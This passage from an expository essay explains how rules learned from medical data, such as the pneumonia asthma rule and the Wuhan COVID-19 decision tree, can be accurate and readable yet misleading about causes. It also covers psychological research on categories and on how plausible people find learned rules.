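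By 1993, Clancey no longer saw a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He wrote that any number of rationalisations for or against a rule are possible as circumstances change, and he now wanted a justification to record what was wrong with the previous version of the rule. This makes sense for the decision not to give tetracycline, which depends on the alternatives and on how much people mind stained teeth. It seems less convincing for the chemistry, since whether the drug binds to growing bone doesn't depend on such circumstances.

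The older view also accounts better for one of his own examples. A fungal meningitis once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area in patients who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally catch it. These cases violated all the rules. According to the newspapers, freak winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. A doctor who knew that people catch the disease through contact with the organism could understand how wind could have spread it, but a program that had only the association between the disease and the valley could not.

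### The Pittsburgh pneumonia project

The best-known case of a learned rule going wrong comes from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s. The researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable than a hospital. They had records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They used 9,847 patients to train several kinds of model and the other 4,352 to test them.

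*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the methods, which learned rules, and *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) gives further details. In the first of two stages, a program called RL searched for rules, starting with broad ones and making them more specific. It kept a rule if the rule's predictions were reliable enough on the training data and it covered at least one patient that no earlier rule had covered. The team ran RL with four standards of reliability and pooled the results into a set of 738 rules.

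A second program, OP, then chose among them. It put the strongest rule first, gave more weight to the patients that rule had misclassified, and used the new weights to pick the next rule, continuing until it had ordered all the rules. Then it tried using no rules, the first rule, the first two, and so on, and kept the set whose errors on the training patients were least costly.

The model's two kinds of error were not equally serious. Calling a patient high risk when she would have been fine at home wastes a hospital bed, but calling her low risk when she goes on to die is far worse. When Ambrosino and colleagues weighted the two errors equally, the model was right about 90% of the test patients, but only because it called nearly everyone low risk, and 422 of the patients it called low risk died. When they weighted a death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as the other error, the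 model called 1,521 patients low risk and 15 of them died. That 1% death rate was about what the doctors on the project wanted, but overall accuracy fell to 45%. A rule's place in the finished model therefore depended on a judgement about how serious each error was, as well as on the data.

The finished models in the 1997 paper had between 90 and 427 rules. If some rules called a patient low risk and others called her high risk, the program added up the strengths on each side and chose the side with the larger total, unlike a rule list, in which the first matching rule decides. Any single rule was easy to read, but a reader couldn't tell from it what the model would predict for a patient.

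The researchers knew that their data had a more basic problem, which was that every patient in the database had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that a model trained on it had learned to predict the risk of dying in hospital, and that using it to send people home meant assuming that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues repeated the assumption and set it apart from the rest of the text for emphasis. They explained that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would settle the question but would be unethical, since some very sick people would end up at home. They suggested a trial that gave the model to some doctors and not to others and compared how their patients did. They also planned to use another study's data, which included patients treated at home.

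So in the 1990s the project's researchers had already identified the general danger in their own models, but neither paper includes the rule that later made the project famous. Both give the same two examples of RL's rules, and no doctor would object to either. One classes patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level as low risk, and the other classes patients with very low blood pressure as high risk.

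### The asthma rule

The famous rule appeared in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project and co-written the 1997 paper. According to their account, the rule learner had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so a model that used this rule to decide whom to send home might send home high-risk patients.

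This is a participant's recollection about twenty years later, but there is better evidence that the pattern itself was real. Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model, which works out a patient's risk by adding up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood urea) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

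A person can inspect each contribution as a graph. The contribution for asthma was negative, as the old rule would suggest. The model also included age, other illnesses and dozens of test results, so it's unlikely that asthma patients looked safer merely because they were, say, younger.

Cooper and colleagues explain that the database recorded "no asthma" both for patients who didn't have it and for patients whose records didn't mention it. The rule therefore compares patients with a recorded history of asthma to everyone else, including any asthmatics whose doctors hadn't written it down. Those asthmatics might well include people who arrived too ill to give a history.

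In 2015, Caruana and colleagues stated as a fact that the patients with asthma did better because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that it brought their risk below average. But none of the study's 46 features recorded whether a patient had been in intensive care or what treatment they received, so the models couldn't have tested this. A later summary, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), is more tentative. The doctors on the project said that the rule was "probably" a true pattern. Asthma patients had probably been admitted at once, possibly to intensive care, and had probably come in sooner because people with asthma pay attention to their breathing.

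If intensive care was saving asthma patients, sending them home could kill them. If they were instead doing well because they came in early, some might have done just as well at home with antibiotics.

A third possibility is that asthma patients gain nothing from either. Suppose that out of every 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, and out of every 1,000 without it, 200 have a severe case and 800 a mild one. One in five patients with a severe case dies, and one in a hundred with a mild case. Doctors admit all the severe cases. As a precaution, they also admit all the mild cases with asthma, but only 200 of the 800 mild cases without it.

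| | Admitted | Deaths in hospital | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| Without asthma | 400 | 42 | 10.5% |

Asthma appears to halve the risk of death only because cautious doctors have filled the asthma group with mild cases. The real model adjusted for many signs of severity, so this selection could explain part of its result, but not all of it unless doctors were responding to something the records missed. Studies of sepsis and COVID-19 have also reported lower mortality among people with asthma, and researchers have proposed other causes there, such as the steroids that many asthma patients inhale. The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but it is a causal claim that people added to the rule.

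The database also can't support the claim that asthma patients have a much higher risk if they stay at home. The claim is reasonable, and the doctors believed it, but the database includes no patients who stayed at home.

Caruana's 2017 summary is also clearer about what was wrong with the rule. The 2015 paper says that models "incorrectly learn" that asthma lowers risk, but in 2017 Caruana writes that learning this is not necessarily right or wrong. An insurance company forecasting how many patients will die should use the asthma pattern, because it makes forecasts under current care more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to send home should not use it, because the hospital needs to know what would happen if it changed that care.

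This also makes the rule hard to fix. Deleting the asthma term from the newer model amounts to assuming that asthma makes no difference at home. Redrawing the term's graph so that asthma raises the risk requires someone to choose the size of the increase, which the data can't be used to estimate. Caruana adds that leaving asthma out of the data won't solve the problem, presumably because related features such as wheezing would carry some of the same pattern.

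### Credit for catching it

The asthma rule shows the value of readable models. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have learned it too, but nobody could inspect a network to check. They could have corrected a network for asthma, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns they didn't know about. They chose logistic regression instead, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it. As Caruana says, you don't need a background in medicine to question the asthma rule.

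As with the nail-fungus branch, though, people questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted their existing beliefs. In the newer model, cancer raised the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, and Caruana and colleagues called this clear and gave several reasons to expect it. They may be right, but the cancer term comes from the same records by the same method, and it would look just as clear if doctors were treating cancer patients less aggressively near the end of life.

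The rule learner also missed some patterns. The newer model showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease and patients with a history of chest pain, and Caruana's later summary also mentions heart disease. He suspects that these patients, too, got care faster and received more of it. The team didn't know about the chest pain and heart disease patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner never produced rules about them. Reading every rule in a model reveals only the patterns that the algorithm happened to turn into rules.

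Even people who know better speculate about causes when a model is readable. The newer model's graph for age shows a small jump in risk at 67 and another at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67 by changing people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor, and they wonder whether the jump at 86 arises because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Risk seems to fall above 100, which they attribute to mild overfitting (the model has fitted noise), though they mention that a few people may have genes that help them survive to a great age. These are sensible guesses, and they label them as speculation. They also warn that it is "tempting to interpret them causally" because the models are intelligible, and that adding or removing a feature would change the graphs for other features.

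This one case is enough to prove that a learned rule can be accurate, readable and dangerous to act on, but not to estimate how common such rules are. It became famous because the rule looked absurd. An equally misleading rule that looked sensible would probably have gone into use without anyone writing a paper about it, so a collection of such stories would be a poor guide to how often people catch these rules.

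### The Wuhan tree

A COVID-19 decision tree from early 2020 looked reasonable. Yan and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, built it from the records of 485 patients at a hospital in Wuhan to predict who would die. The tree uses three blood markers: lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells; C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation; and lymphocytes, white blood cells that often become scarce in severe COVID-19.

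```
LDH 365 U/L or higher?
|
+-- yes: predict death
|
+-- no: CRP below 41.2 mg/L?
    |
    +-- yes: predict survival
    |
    +-- no: lymphocytes above 14.7% of white cells?
        |
        +-- yes: predict survival
        |
        +-- no: predict death
```

Yan and colleagues reported that this tree, which is also a rule list, predicted deaths more than ten days ahead with over 90% accuracy. They pointed out that the markers made medical sense, since high LDH is associated with tissue damage. A test that a doctor could do in her head from routine blood work was attractive in the first months of a pandemic.

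Within a year, Barish and colleagues in New York, Quanjel and colleagues in the Netherlands, and Dupuis and colleagues in French intensive care units had tried the tree on their own patients. It did much worse than the original figures had suggested, and Barish and colleagues concluded that it had limited clinical use.

There are at least two likely reasons, and neither has to do with whether LDH causes death. One is that Yan and colleagues trained the tree on each patient's last blood sample, and then tried it on earlier samples. By the last sample, a patient is often either close to death or ready to go home, and the two are fairly easy to tell apart. A doctor in an emergency department has only the first sample, and most of her patients are somewhere in between.

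The other is the share of patients who die. Of the 375 patients Yan and colleagues used to build the tree, 174 died, or about 46%. Suppose a test correctly flags 90% of the patients who will die and correctly clears 90% of those who will live. In a group where 46% die, about 88% of the patients it flags will die. If the same test is used for the same disease in a group where 10% die, only half of the patients it flags will die.

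The tree's failure in new hospitals doesn't show that it had missed the real causes, because a tree that splits on real causes can also fail in a new place. In the strep example, the 82% for patients who took penicillin depended on how few of them had a resistant strain. In a town where half the strains are resistant, the figure would be 65%, so the leaf's number would be badly wrong there even though the split is on a real cause.

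Even if the tree had predicted well in new hospitals, that would not have shown that it had found causes. If doctors everywhere rush asthma patients into intensive care, the asthma rule will hold up in every hospital, yet sending those patients home will be dangerous in all of them. Outside validation is the right way to check whether a tree's predictions can be trusted elsewhere, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the tree's markers, which we need to know to tell whether they are causes.

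Tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that doctors also gave to some COVID-19 patients, blocks a signal that makes the liver produce CRP. A patient's CRP can therefore fall sharply after a dose whether or not she is getting better. If her LDH is below the tree's threshold and her lymphocytes are low, the drop alone can move her from a leaf that predicts death to one that predicts survival.

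## The psychology of categories: why a learned rule looks like a natural explanation

A doctor who reads "if insulin, then 30%" learns how often one group of patients has a disease. She may feel that she has also learned something about why they have it. Experiments on how people form categories suggest several reasons for this feeling. Most of these experiments used chairs, dogs and imaginary animals, so applying their results to learned rules is usually an inference.

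### Nested groups in memory

In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian published a study in which people judged simple sentences true or false as fast as they could. Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions* describes the idea behind it. Quillian, a computer scientist, wanted to build a program that understood language. To save space, his program stored each fact once, at the most general level where it held. It stored the fact that animals eat under "animal" and the fact that fish swim under "fish", and applied both to sharks by following a chain of "is a" links.

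Collins, a psychologist, wondered whether human memory might work the same way. If it did, people should confirm "a shark can bite" quickly, "a shark can swim" more slowly and "a shark can eat" more slowly still, because each step up the chain would take time. The timings fitted this prediction, with each level adding about 75 milliseconds.

A decision tree looks much the same when drawn. Insulin users over 60 fall within insulin users, who fall within all patients, and every condition on the path to a leaf is true of every patient in that leaf. Someone used to categories like shark, fish and animal might take these groups for kinds of patient, though Collins and Quillian did not test this.

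Their diagram appears in almost every cognitive psychology textbook, according to Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic in *Semantic Memory Redux*, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Later researchers often failed to find the extra time that each level was supposed to add. Some proposed that people compare features instead of climbing a hierarchy, so they count an Airedale as an animal because it moves, breathes and reproduces.

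People know some familiar animals much better than others, so Murphy and colleagues taught people new material instead. In their first experiment, people studied coloured shapes that followed hidden regularities, such as every brown shape being large. In the second they learned nested categories of artificial bugs, and in the third a tree of invented categories. The timings that the hierarchical model predicts appeared only in the fourth experiment, where people learned the hierarchy by memorising pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason through it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

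People also reason inconsistently about familiar hierarchies. Hampton found in 1982 that people agree that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but deny that car seats are furniture. This can't happen in a decision tree, where every case in a leaf also belongs to all the groups above it.

### The level people prefer, and the score a tree uses

People seem to favour one level of a hierarchy over the others. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) asked 200 students to list the attributes of everyday things at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. They counted an attribute of an item if at least six of the 20 students given its name listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists.

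| General category | Attributes in common | One level down (average) | Two levels down (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 (such as chair) | 7.8 (such as kitchen chair) |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 (such as hammer) | 9.2 (such as claw hammer) |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 (such as car) | 16.8 (such as sports car) |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 (such as sparrow) | 16.5 (such as song sparrow) |

Pieces of furniture have almost nothing in common, chairs have a lot in common, and kitchen chairs have only slightly more. Rosch and colleagues called the middle level "basic". Adults usually name things at this level, and children learn its names first. The researchers had expected "sparrow" to be basic, but for the students they tested it was "bird". They wondered whether the basic level for a fish expert would be "trout" and "salmon".

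Corter and Gluck (1985), in *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization*, offer a formula for predicting which level people will prefer. Imagine guessing an object's attributes, choosing each possible value as often as it occurs. The "category utility" of a category c is the improvement in your guesses once someone tells you whether the object belongs to c. For a single attribute it is

utility = P(c) × Σ P(f | c)² + P(not c) × Σ P(f | not c)² − Σ P(f)²

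where each sum runs over the attribute's possible values f. For several attributes, one adds up the results.

They checked the formula against earlier experiments. In one, people learned names for imaginary tools at three levels and were fastest at the middle level. In another, researchers had built three hierarchies so that a different level would be fastest in each. This version of the formula ranked the fastest level first in all three hierarchies. For the tools, it ranked the middle level tied for first. Three rival measures did much worse.

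This formula matches the arithmetic of decision trees. If an attribute has two values, with shares p and 1 − p, then p² + (1 − p)² equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is one minus the Gini impurity. The utility of a category for one attribute is therefore the same as the drop in impurity that CART uses to choose a split. With insulin as the category and kidney disease as the attribute, both are about 0.015. The impression that a good split resembles a natural category therefore has some basis.

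But the likeness ends once there is more than one attribute. Suppose an animal shelter has 50 dogs and 50 cats, and half of each live outdoors. Fleas affect 40% of outdoor animals and 10% of indoor ones, regardless of species.

| Division | Utility for barking | Utility for retractable claws | Utility for fleas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Outdoor and indoor | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

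By the total, dogs and cats are much better categories. An algorithm trained to predict fleas chooses splits only by how well they predict fleas, so it splits on living outdoors and ignores species. If it were trained to predict barking, it would split the same animals by species. The order of questions in a tree depends on which outcome someone chose, but dogs are a kind of animal whatever the shelter wants to predict.

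Corter and Gluck suggest that groupings with high utility might be easier to explain to a computer system's users. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments they analysed did not test it, because they measured how fast people recognised and named things.

### A leaf as a portrait of a typical case

A rule's antecedent looks like an old-fashioned definition, a list of features that every member of a category must have. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested whether everyday categories work this way. They took 20 items from each of six categories, such as fruit and vehicles, and had 400 students list attributes for six items each. They scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up the scores of an item's attributes to measure its family resemblance.

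Hardly any attribute applied to all 20 items in a category. Four of the six categories had one such attribute, and the other two had none. But the more family resemblance an item had, the more typical other people had judged it to be, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Items with more family resemblance were also easier to learn in artificial categories made of letter strings, where the researchers could control the overlap. A prototype in this sense is a typical member or summary of a category, and other cases belong to the category to the extent that they resemble it.

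People who heard about these results generally insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name any. Rosch and Mervis traced this illusion to people thinking of a category's most typical members, which do share many attributes. The five most typical vehicles, including cars and trucks, shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two.

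Readers of a leaf could easily fall for a similar illusion. "If insulin, then 30%" may bring to mind an elderly patient with failing kidneys. The tree marks this leaf as high risk, and all 160 patients in it use insulin, but the rule does not give their ages, and 112 of them don't have kidney disease. Rosch and Mervis did not study anything like a leaf, so we don't know how often readers form such a picture.

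Everyday categories also have unclear boundaries. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed with one another about bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. A leaf has no such doubtful cases. The Wuhan tree predicts death for a patient with an LDH level of 365, while a patient at 364 goes on to the next test and may be predicted to survive. Someone who reads the leaf as a kind of patient will probably expect these two to be borderline cases, and medically they are, but the rule doesn't mark them as such.

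### Rules that count features, and models built on prototypes

An ordinary rule applies only when all of its conditions are met, so it excludes a patient who meets four out of five just as it excludes one who meets none. An "M of N" rule applies to any case that meets at least M of its N conditions. In the 1990s Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik built Trepan, a program that approximates a neural network with a decision tree whose tests can take this form.

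Psychiatrists have long used such a rule to diagnose a major depressive episode. The American diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms, including either depressed mood or loss of interest. Two people with the diagnosis may share only one symptom, so the category is much closer to a family resemblance than to a definition.

A tree that tests one feature at a time represents such a pattern badly. For the rule "at least three of five", there are ten ways to have exactly three of the features. Each needs its own "yes" leaf, because the path to that leaf must test all three features that are present. There are also ten ways to have exactly two, and each needs its own "no" leaf, because the path must test all three missing features. The smallest possible tree therefore has 20 leaves, and the smallest for "at least five of nine" has 252. Each path lists particular features as present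 or absent, so a reader who studies one path will not discover that the rule depends only on how many features are present.

Other models use prototypes instead of conditions. The Bayesian Case Model, which Been Kim, Cynthia Rudin and Julie Shah published in 2014, sorts cases into groups and represents each group by a real case from the data. It also marks which of that case's features matter for the group. This removes one source of error, because the reader sees an actual member of the group and doesn't have to imagine one.

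Kim, Rudin and Shah tested their model on people, which few studies in this field have done for machine-learned groups. They asked 24 participants to assign recipes to groups. Participants got about 86% right when they saw the ingredients of each group's prototype recipe, and about 71% right when they saw lists of typical ingredients from a standard topic model, which finds sets of items that often occur together. This is good evidence that a prototype helps people apply a learned grouping. But the study did not compare prototypes with a rule list or a tree, and people can put a recipe in the right group without knowing why its ingredients go together.

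Software designers often treat these formats as interchangeable. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 lay people twelve forms of explanation that can be read without technical knowledge, including decision rules, decision trees and prototypical examples. All three are readable, but a prototype can mislead about causes as easily as a rule can. A typical insulin user with kidney disease would suggest the same wrong conclusion as the insulin rule.

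### "Because it is a dog"

Category membership alone sometimes passes for a reason. "Because it is a dog" is an acceptable answer when a child asks why an animal barks, but a poor one when the child asks why it wears a collar, even though most dogs wear collars.

Prasada and Dillingham (2006), in *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*, reported six experiments on this difference. They call the connection between dogs and having four legs "principled" because people think a dog has four legs by virtue of being a dog, but don't think it is brown for that reason. People also think things should have their principled features. They see something wrong with a watch that doesn't tell the time, but not with a barn that isn't red. The difference remained when the features were equally common, so people are not just responding to frequency.

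Young children make the same distinction. *The development of principled connections and kind representations* (Haward, Wagner and colleagues, 2018) tested the expectations of 43 children aged four and five, 33 aged six and seven, and 36 adults. In a second experiment, children and adults were asked to explain features, and both gave answers such as "because it is a dog" more often for principled features than for merely common ones. Neither experiment showed any change with age.

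A sentence such as "she has kidney disease because she is an insulin user" has the same form as "it barks because it is a dog". But the tree supplies only the frequency of kidney disease among insulin users, which doesn't show whether the disease is related to being an insulin user as barking is to being a dog or as wearing a collar is. The reader has to decide that, and the form of the sentence encourages her to assume the first.

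Haward, Carey and Prasada (2021), in *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations*, show how much the wording matters. They introduced 510 adults to eight invented kinds of thing, including a furry creature called a blick. Each person read one of six descriptions of its fur, such as "It has fur because it is a blick" or "Almost all blicks have fur", then saw a blick without fur and said whether something was wrong with it. People who had read "because", or one of three similar wordings, were more inclined to say yes. "Almost all" did not have this effect, even though people took fur to be characteristic of blicks whichever description they had read.

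This is somewhat reassuring about learned rules, because stating a frequency, even a very high one, did not make people treat the feature as part of what the thing is. The problem starts when someone rewrites the frequency as a "because". This conclusion extrapolates from blicks to patients, and people may think of "insulin users" as a much looser group than a species.

Dropping the percentage is also risky. Haward and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 10% of an imaginary species, lorches, had purple feathers. When the feature was distinctive or dangerous, 55% of people still accepted the sentence "Lorches have purple feathers". Yet people who hear only that sentence expect nearly all lorches to have them. Similarly, a doctor could fairly summarise the 30% leaf as "insulin users get kidney disease", and a listener could conclude that nearly all of them do.

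Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, would say that whether such an answer explains anything depends on who is asking. A car may be red because it reflects certain wavelengths, or because its owner likes red, and each answer suits a different questioner. They count a reason as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the question's purpose, helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. "Because she uses insulin" meets these conditions for a clerk who wants to know why the software flagged a record, but not for a patient who wants to protect her kidneys, since it might lead her to stop taking a drug she needs.

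### Theories, deep causes and single causes

The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that resemblance can't hold a category together, because any two things are alike in countless ways. A plum and a lawnmower can both be dropped, for example. They thought people rely on theories about why features go together. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully clothed, we conclude that he is drunk. We know what alcohol does to judgement, so drunkenness would explain the jump, even though nobody lists jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people.

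If they are right, a reader who meets a learned rule will look for a theory that connects its two halves, and will often find one. The theory may draw on accurate knowledge, as when the kidney specialist thinks of diabetes, or on a mistaken belief, such as that insulin strains the kidneys. Their view also implies that the sense of explanation should disappear if the column were called "feature 17".

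People's theories also affect how much weight they give to each feature. Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues reported in 2000 that people care most about features that cause the others, which they called the causal status effect. In one experiment, people read about imaginary animals called roobans, which tend to eat fruit, have sticky feet and build nests in trees. Some also read that eating fruit makes the feet sticky, which lets the animals build the nests. They then rated how likely various animals were to be roobans. An animal that lacked only the first cause, eating fruit, got roughly 27 out of 100. One that lacked only the sticky feet got about 40, and one that lacked only the nests got just over 60.

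The tree that split on hypertension left out smoking, the deeper cause. Anyone who expects the most important feature to be the deepest cause will therefore misread the tree. Ahn's participants were not shown decision trees, so it is uncertain how many readers have this expectation when they read one.

Nancy Kim and Ahn (2002) asked clinical psychologists to draw how the symptoms of various mental disorders affect one another, and later gave them descriptions of imaginary patients. The diagnostic manual counted many of these symptoms equally, but the clinicians were more likely to diagnose a disorder when a patient had the symptoms they had drawn as causes than when the patient had those they had drawn as effects. They brought their own causal theories to a published rule that only counted symptoms. Committees of psychiatrists wrote that rule, and nobody has shown that clinicians would treat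 a rule learned from data the same way, but it would be surprising if they were more careful with it.

A preference for simple causes may add to the appeal of short rules. Tania Lombrozo (2007) told people about an alien with two symptoms. One disease could explain both, or two other diseases could explain one each. With no other information, nearly everyone preferred the single disease. She then made the single disease rare. If it affects one alien in 200 and each of the others independently affects one in ten, one alien in 100 has the pair, which makes the pair twice as likely as the single disease. People needed much stronger odds than the arithmetic requires before they gave up the single disease, and those who chose it when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how common it was. But people mostly chose the pair when the probabilities clearly favoured it.

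Lombrozo varied the number of causes, and a condition in a rule need not be a cause, so her results don't show that people will find "if insulin, then 30%" convincing because it has only one condition. Michael Pacer and Lombrozo found in 2017 that people count the causes that remain unexplained. By that measure, diabetes is a very simple account of the insulin table, because one cause produces both the insulin use and the kidney disease. The preference for simplicity might therefore lead a reader away from the insulin rule once she thinks of diabetes. Researchers have separately tested whether people find shorter learned rules more plausible by asking them to rate such rules.

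### Trees that describe how people decide

Gerd Gigerenzer, Laura Martignon and others have argued that people often do decide the way a simple decision tree does, by asking a few questions in a fixed order and stopping at the first decisive answer. They call this model a fast-and-frugal tree. Every question has at least one answer that leads straight to a decision, and both answers to the last question do, so the tree is a rule list with one condition per rule.

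The best-known example comes from a hospital in Michigan, where doctors were sending about 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. Lee Green and David Mehr, who described the case in 1997, gave them a simple procedure:

```
Certain change on the electrocardiogram (the ST segment)?
|
+-- yes: coronary care unit
|
+-- no: is chest pain the main complaint?
    |
    +-- no: regular bed
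    |
    +-- yes: any of a few other warning signs?
        |
        +-- yes: coronary care unit
        |
        +-- no: regular bed
```

When a doctor follows this tree, it explains why the patient is in the coronary care unit, but not why the patient has heart trouble. The first explanation meets Woodward's conditions, since a different electrocardiogram would have led the doctor to a different decision.

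The researchers gave these doctors the tree. It is harder to show that people use one of their own accord. Mandeep Dhami (2003) observed bail hearings in two London courts and fitted simple models to the magistrates' decisions. In one court, three questions predicted about nine decisions in ten: whether the prosecution had opposed bail or asked for conditions, whether an earlier court had imposed conditions, and whether the police had imposed them. These questions predicted decisions better than a model that weighed all the information, although the law required magistrates to consider many other factors, such as the seriousness of the offence.

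Even so, a tree that predicts decisions may not describe how people reach them. Prosecutors presumably oppose bail more often in serious cases, so a magistrate who thought only about seriousness could make many of the decisions the tree predicts. A better test would change one fact at a time. If magistrates stop at the first decisive answer, changing a fact that comes later in the tree should not change the decision.

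Response times offer another test, much as they did for Collins and Quillian. In 2007 Arndt Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier studied people who chose between options using facts they had memorised. Some people's choices fitted a strategy of checking one fact at a time and stopping at the first that separated the options. These people took longer when the strategy required more facts, as one would expect if they were checking them in order.

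So a learned tree can describe a real process, but only if the column it predicts records decisions. A tree that learned the tetracycline rule from doctors' prescriptions would correctly describe a doctor's reason for not giving a child the drug. The insulin tree can't describe anyone's reasons, because it predicts a disease, and nobody decided which patients would get it.

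## Experiments on which learned rules people find plausible

Most of the experiments on categories used everyday ones, such as chairs, or invented ones, such as blicks and roobans. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) instead asked people about rules that algorithms had learned from data.

They distinguish comprehensible models from plausible ones. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. The rule "The temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days" is easy to apply, but hardly anyone would accept it. Neither definition requires a rule to be true or to name a cause.

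### Choosing between two rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues learned rules from four datasets. One labels 8,124 mushrooms as poisonous or edible. The other three cover traffic accidents in 146 countries, quality of living in 230 cities and ratings of 2,000 films, and their features come from a public database built from Wikipedia. The researchers wanted topics where ordinary people would understand a rule but couldn't reliably tell whether it was right. One rule predicts a low risk of traffic accidents in Serbo-Croatian-speaking states established in 2006, a description that fits Montenegro, Serbia and almost no other country.

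The researchers made 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. Each rule appeared on screen as a list of conditions that had to hold "simultaneously", followed by the prediction. People picked one of five answers, from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. In the instructions, the researchers asked how plausible the rules seemed and told people they didn't need to check the facts.

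The participants were crowdworkers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who earned seven cents a judgement. They first had to pass a quiz that included pairs of rules differing only in the order of their conditions, for which the right answer was no preference. Over five experiments, 390 people made 2,958 judgements. In 2,056 of these they compared rules, and in the rest they rated how relevant particular features or conditions were.

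The first experiment tested whether people prefer shorter rules, and did not show them how accurate the rules were.

| Dataset | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation of length with plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people leaned towards the longer rule. Only the values for mushrooms and cities differ significantly from zero. The mushroom result comes from ten pairs, and the analysis treated all 250 judgements as independent, so a few unusual pairs could account for much of it. Still, people did not clearly prefer shorter rules in any of the datasets, although most rule-learning programs favour them.

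### Why a longer rule can appeal

Preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily a logical error. Adding a condition to a rule can never enlarge the group it covers, but a long rule isn't always a short rule with extra conditions. On the mushroom data, one learning method started its list with "if it smells foul, it is poisonous", which covered 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Another method started with a rule that had five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. This rule covered 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, and it also describes the mushroom more fully.

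Fürnkranz and colleagues note that a trunk is enough to tell an elephant from any other animal, but someone who wants to know what elephants are like would also want to hear about their size, grey skin and tusks. They cite a 1993 study in which Igor Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred a method that showed how much each feature counted for or against a diagnosis.

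People can make a real mistake when one rule is a narrower version of the other. Suppose 40 of the 160 insulin users are over 60 and have high blood pressure, and 16 of those 40 have kidney disease.

| Rule | Patients covered | With kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| If insulin, then kidney disease | 160 | 48 (30%) |
| If insulin, over 60 and high blood pressure, then kidney disease | 40 | 16 (40%) |

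The second rule sounds more like a description of a typical kidney patient, so a reader may think that a patient is more likely to meet all three of its conditions than to use insulin. But everyone who fits the second rule also fits the first. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1983 example, Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. When asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% of people chose the second. Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller, and Tversky and Kahneman attributed the choice to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles one's idea of it.

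However, a reader would be right to think that a patient covered by the second rule is more likely to be ill, since the patient's risk is 40% instead of 30%. A person who calls the second rule "more plausible" could mean either thing. Fürnkranz and colleagues didn't ask which one people meant, and they also used pairs in which neither rule contained the other. Their first experiment therefore can't show how often people commit the conjunction fallacy with learned rules.

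Another possible reason is that some people read the "and" in a rule as "or". The word can work that way in ordinary speech, as in "He invited friends and colleagues", where a guest could be just one of the two. When Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked people to shade a diagram for the Linda problem, about a quarter of them shaded everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist. Someone who reads a rule this way would think that each extra condition makes it cover more cases.

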